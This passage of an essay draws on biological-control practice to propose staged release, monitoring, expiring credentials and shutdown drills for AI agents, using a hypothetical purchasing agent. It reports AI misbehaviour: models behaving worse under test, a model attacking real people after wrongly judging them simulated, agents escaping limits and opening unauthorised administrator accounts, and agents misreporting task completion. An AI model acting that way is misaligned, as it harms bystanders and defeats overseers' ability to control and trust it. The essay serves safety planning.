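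OpenAI has measured a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one, and true and false purposes shifted the results in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use. The comparison depends on researchers recognizing failures in real use, and any they miss would make real use look safer than it is.

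A model may also behave badly because it thinks it is in a simulation. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and advise testers not to excuse bad behavior on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation.

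Biologists can allow for the bias in their tests because it nearly always runs in the same direction. With AI agents, the direction seems to depend on the model, the task and how the model interprets the test. A failure is still a warning, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an insect. For this reason, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model sabotages safety research in a simulated AI company. It also examines how readily and how well the model distinguishes such a scenario from real use.

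### How well AI forecasts have held up

Comparing a test's forecast with what happened after release shows how far to trust the test. Hinz and colleagues did this for weed control, but few such comparisons exist for AI. The most thorough is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. They removed an older model's last answer from real ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write a replacement. Because the conversations were real, the new model suspected it was being tested about as rarely as it did in ordinary use. The team counted various kinds of misbehavior in the new answers and used the counts as a forecast.

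The team checked forecasts for several releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also gave a forecast. The new method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, about as many as guessing would. The new method was less accurate when rates changed little. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were better than assuming no change for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior.

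The team's worst forecast was for a habit of using web search as a pretend calculator. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The main cause appears to be that the test setup did not fully reproduce the real product's tools and software. The team estimates that its largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the setup had done so.

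These forecasts are for chat, and agents' behavior is harder to forecast. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of OpenAI's private ones, and their forecasts were within about a factor of three on average. But for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely connected with agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task is complete, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The company with the purchasing agent would therefore have the least reliable forecasts for the behavior that matters most to it.

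A company could still borrow the no-choice test by removing every permitted way to finish a task. For example, it could tell the agent to buy a blender that is out of stock at every approved store, while an unapproved seller offers one in return for the user's password. If the agent hands over the password, the company learns that the agent may break rules to finish a task. If the agent refuses, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognized the test.

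Biologists cannot narrow a beetle's diet, but the company can give its agent a card that works only at approved stores and stops at $200 a month. The bank enforces those limits however the agent behaves. Reid and colleagues recommend testing such limits by having people take the place of the agent's model and try to break out. This test does not depend on the model behaving well. The companies whose agents escaped in 2026 had also thought their limits were sound, so the company should test the limits at least as hard as it tests the agent.

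### Releasing in stages

Biologists can stop a staged release only until the insect establishes itself. A company that hosts its agents can set exactly how many run, hold that number steady, and reduce it later, so staged release can work better for AI agents than for insects.

Current guidance already recommends similar practices. Researchers, AI companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 set out ten principles for managing AI agents. Under one of them, *validated deployment*, an agent needs clear criteria for release, updates and withdrawal. The criteria should be stricter for agents that act more freely, can do more, or work in more sensitive fields. Developers build the tests, the organizations that deploy the agent set the criteria, and outsiders verify that the agent meets them. Assessment continues while the agent runs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly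 advises customers to give agents more freedom step by step, with human oversight, and to design systems that automatically reduce that freedom after a security problem.

None of this guidance specifies how large each of the company's steps should be. Suppose each purchasing agent makes five purchases a week and the first two stages last four weeks each. The first stage, with 100 users, would produce 2,000 purchases. If none went seriously wrong, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 0.15%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. At that rate, a million users making five million purchases a week would have 7,500 serious errors a week. If the second stage, with 10,000 users, produced 200,000 purchases and no serious errors, that upper estimate would fall to 75 a week.

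This arithmetic covers only errors that agents make separately. Suppose one agent in 100 is waiting for a certain television to drop in price, and a store has 500 in stock when it does. With 100 users, one agent places an order. With 10,000 users, 100 agents do, and the store can easily fill the orders. With a million users, 10,000 agents try to buy the 500 televisions within minutes. The problem doesn't appear at the second stage, just as releasing a few beetles may reveal little about releasing many. An extra stage of 100,000 users would reveal it with 1,000 orders, while it was still small. Crawley and Tanaka call such gradual increases *population pacing*, and propose them for the more dangerous case of agents that increase their own numbers.

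The company should write down what would stop each stage before it begins. The table gives possible signs.

| Users | What the stage can show | Sign that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Whether agents keep to their limits with real people and real stores | One purchase without the required approval, or one agent that keeps acting after its owner cancels it |
| 10,000 | How often rarer errors happen, and whether one trick works on many agents | Eight serious errors when the forecast was three, or one misleading store page that fools several users' agents |
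| 1,000,000 | Effects on stores, prices and other shoppers | Agents place more than 5% of a day's orders for any product at any store, or the company cannot account for every running agent |

The figure is set at eight to allow for chance, since eight or more errors would occur only about 1% of the time if the forecast of three were correct. The 5% limit is a judgment, and the company would probably have to adjust it after talking to stores.

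A release can grow in range as well as in numbers. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organization governs, agents from several organizations that share agreed rules, and agents in open environments where no one is in charge. A purchasing agent that deals only with stores that have signed an agreement belongs to the second group. The company running it could keep it there until it has a record with 10,000 users before letting it buy from unknown sellers. The company should also cap the number of running agents, because one user's agent may start several helper agents.

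Staging has to begin before an agent reaches its first customer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because its causes arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants outside testers to have the same access as employees. UK AISI treated its own July incident much as a laboratory would treat an escape from quarantine. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident.

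### Monitoring after release

AI companies' records give them far better data on a released agent than biologists usually have on a released insect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should no longer center on tests before release and should rely more on staged release, live data from agents in use, incident handling, and an authorization that companies must renew. The European Union's AI Act already requires monitoring after release for systems it classes as high-risk.

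Someone still has to review the records, usually by having one AI model check another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated. If models increasingly give invalid reasons for their actions, as Mythos 5 did, their written reasoning will be less useful for this review.

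A second difficulty is that serious errors are rare, so most alerts would be false. Suppose the company's monitor catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags one ordinary purchase in 1,000. With a million users and 75 serious errors a week, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms and 68 true ones. Reviewers would read about 75 alerts for each real error, and at five minutes per alert the work would take more than ten full-time staff. Without those staff, nobody would act on the alerts, as happened with OpenAI's first warning about its message board.

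The company's records also cover only its own side of each transaction. They may show that an agent requested 40 refunds, but not that a small shop spent a day dealing with them. New Zealand's biologists survey plants that their insects were not meant to attack, and the company could similarly survey a random sample of stores, including some that have never complained.

A store can report a problem only if it knows whose agent it dealt with. Earlier agents often logged in as if they were the user. Newer standards let an agent identify itself as an agent and prove what its user has authorized it to do. OpenAI cryptographically signs the web requests that ChatGPT's agent sends so that websites can verify where they came from, and the internet company Cloudflare checks signatures of the same kind.

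Registries are at an earlier stage, and a list of names is not enough. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 90 each. An operator with many agents can have them vouch for one another, which is called a *Sybil attack*. The purchasing agent might then trust a seller whose hundred good reviews all came from the seller's own agents. Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent to a verified person or organization, so that a registry could count those hundred reviews as one.

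Such a scheme works where a marketplace can require it. On the open web nobody has that authority, and Reid and colleagues note that the infrastructure to monitor whole populations of agents there does not yet exist. A company can monitor its own agents more closely than anyone has monitored an insect, but the combined effect of many companies' agents may go as unnoticed as the effect of an old parasitoid introduction on native moths.

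### Exit strategies and releases designed to end

IUCN asks planners for an exit strategy, while a release of sterile insects ends by itself. AI agents can have both protections. One of the Singapore principles is that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and that the agent should not be able to interfere with the controls. Engineers achieve this by putting the controls in separate software that the agent cannot change. IBM's controls range from slowing the agent down, to cutting off its access to sensitive systems, to shutting it down permanently.

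Expiring credentials are the closest counterpart to releasing sterile organisms. Many agents exist for only a few minutes, so developers increasingly give them credentials that expire automatically. The company could do the same for its persistent purchasing agents by making the card and store logins expire every 30 days unless the owner renews them.

The benefit of an expiry grows with time. If 2% of a million users lost interest each month without closing their accounts, about 215,000 agents would still be shopping for them after a year. With a 30-day expiry, there would never be many more than 20,000.

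Such a safeguard can fail, as it did in California's 1981 fruit fly campaign, when some of the supposedly sterile flies were fertile. The equivalent would be an agent that could renew its own credentials, or that had opened an account the expiry did not cover, as OpenAI's agents did when they created administrator accounts at Hugging Face. Renewal should require the owner to act through a channel the agent cannot use, such as the bank's own app. The company should also record every account an agent opens.

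Expiring credentials work even for an agent that runs on a downloaded model. No one can recall the model, but a bank can let the agent's card lapse and a store can refuse its login. An agent that steals new credentials would escape this limit, so expiry restrains careless agents much better than hostile ones.

After stopping a purchasing agent, its owner can still reverse some of what it did by returning goods or canceling subscriptions. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that a user can reverse each group as a unit. But no one can take back a home address that the agent has sent to a dishonest seller. The company could delay the least reversible actions, for example by holding each message to a new seller for an hour so that the owner can cancel it.

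The company can also practice withdrawing its agents, which biologists cannot do with an established beetle. Before it moves from 100 users to 10,000, it could shut down every agent without warning its staff, time the shutdown, and look for anything still running, such as unfinished orders or forgotten helpers. OpenAI took nine days to find a remaining version of the model involved in the Hugging Face attack. After a practice run, a company would at least know how long a real shutdown is likely to take.

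### Counting the cost of not releasing

New Zealand's regulators can weigh the benefits of a release against its harms. For most AI agents, the company that profits from the release decides whether to go ahead. The US standards agency NIST recommends explicitly deciding whether to proceed, with thresholds for performance and risk, but its framework is voluntary.

A rough calculation for the purchasing agent shows why such thresholds matter. Suppose the agent saves each user $10 a month. Delaying its release to a million people by a month would then cost them $10 million. After the first stage, the company could not rule out 7,500 serious errors a week, or about 30,000 over four weeks. At $100 each, these would cost $3 million. Based on these figures, the company should skip the second stage and release the agent to everyone.

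The calculation is misleading because it treats errors as independent. All the agents run on the same model, so a single deceptive web page could fool most of them on the same day. With a limit of $200 on each card, the largest possible loss is $200 million. The calculation also leaves out losses to people who gain nothing from the agent, such as sellers, just as the economic returns from weed control leave out harm to a wild thistle.

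Minimum standards like New Zealand's, which no benefit can override, would guard against this mistake. For an AI agent, the standards might require a spending limit the agent cannot change, an owner who can stop it, and a known person or company that is responsible for it. This part of the practice carries over well because an assessor can check all three before release without forecasting anything.

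The argument that waiting can do harm carries over less often. It is strongest when delay causes an irreversible loss, as with Hawaii's wiliwili trees. People who wait two months for a shopping agent lose some money and convenience. An agent that repairs security flaws while attackers are exploiting them would be closer to the wasp that saved the trees, and a regulator would have good reason to treat it differently.

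Refusing a release can also push people toward something worse, as when New Zealand refused to import the rabbit virus and farmers smuggled it in. Anyone can already install OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. OpenClaw and its offshoots have grown faster than any earlier open-source project. Some people who could not get the company's purchasing agent would probably give their card details to an agent with no spending limit. An assessor should count that risk but ask for evidence of it, because every company could make the same claim.

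### Agents change too fast, and rivals will not wait

The length of a useful trial depends on how quickly evidence accumulates, so biologists' methods can work for AI agents despite the common objection that AI develops too quickly. New Zealand's heather beetle took about two decades to show its full effect, by which time an AI model would be long obsolete. But 10,000 purchasing agents would make 200,000 purchases in four weeks, more events than most insect surveys record in years.

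Some effects will still take time to appear, however many agents there are. Sellers may learn over months how to exploit the agents, and owners may gradually stop checking what they buy. The company can study such effects after the release if it keeps a comparison group, for example 10,000 people on the waiting list who agree to be surveyed for a year. The cage experiments near Adelaide made the same kind of comparison, between caged and open branches.

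Frequent updates are a harder problem, because a provider may replace the model before a year-long study is finished. Biologists had a similar problem when they released an untested population of the gorse pod moth. A new model should count as a new release. The company could first replay recent records with it, as OpenAI's team did with conversations, and then give it to 100 users again. The later stages could move faster if the results matched those of the old model. This would not reveal the slow effects, and evidence about them would always be somewhat out of date.

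The other objection is that a careful company will lose its customers to a careless one. In the example, the first two stages take only eight weeks, and the company learns from real customers throughout. But eight weeks can matter in a new market, and rehearsing shutdowns and employing ten people to read alerts raises the company's costs.

Rules that apply to every competitor would remove much of this disadvantage. New Zealand's approval process, for example, binds every importer. Banks and large stores could set similar rules for purchasing agents, even without a new law. If they accepted only agents with a verified owner, a spending limit and credentials that expire, a careless company would have to meet the same conditions as a careful one. Banks and stores have a reason to do this because they bear some of the cost of disputed payments.

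Such conditions apply only within the system that enforces them. A store that turns away unidentified agents protects itself but cannot stop them from shopping elsewhere. Small sellers who want the business may accept any agent that can pay, and Reid and colleagues expect participation in shared standards to remain voluntary and incomplete in open environments.
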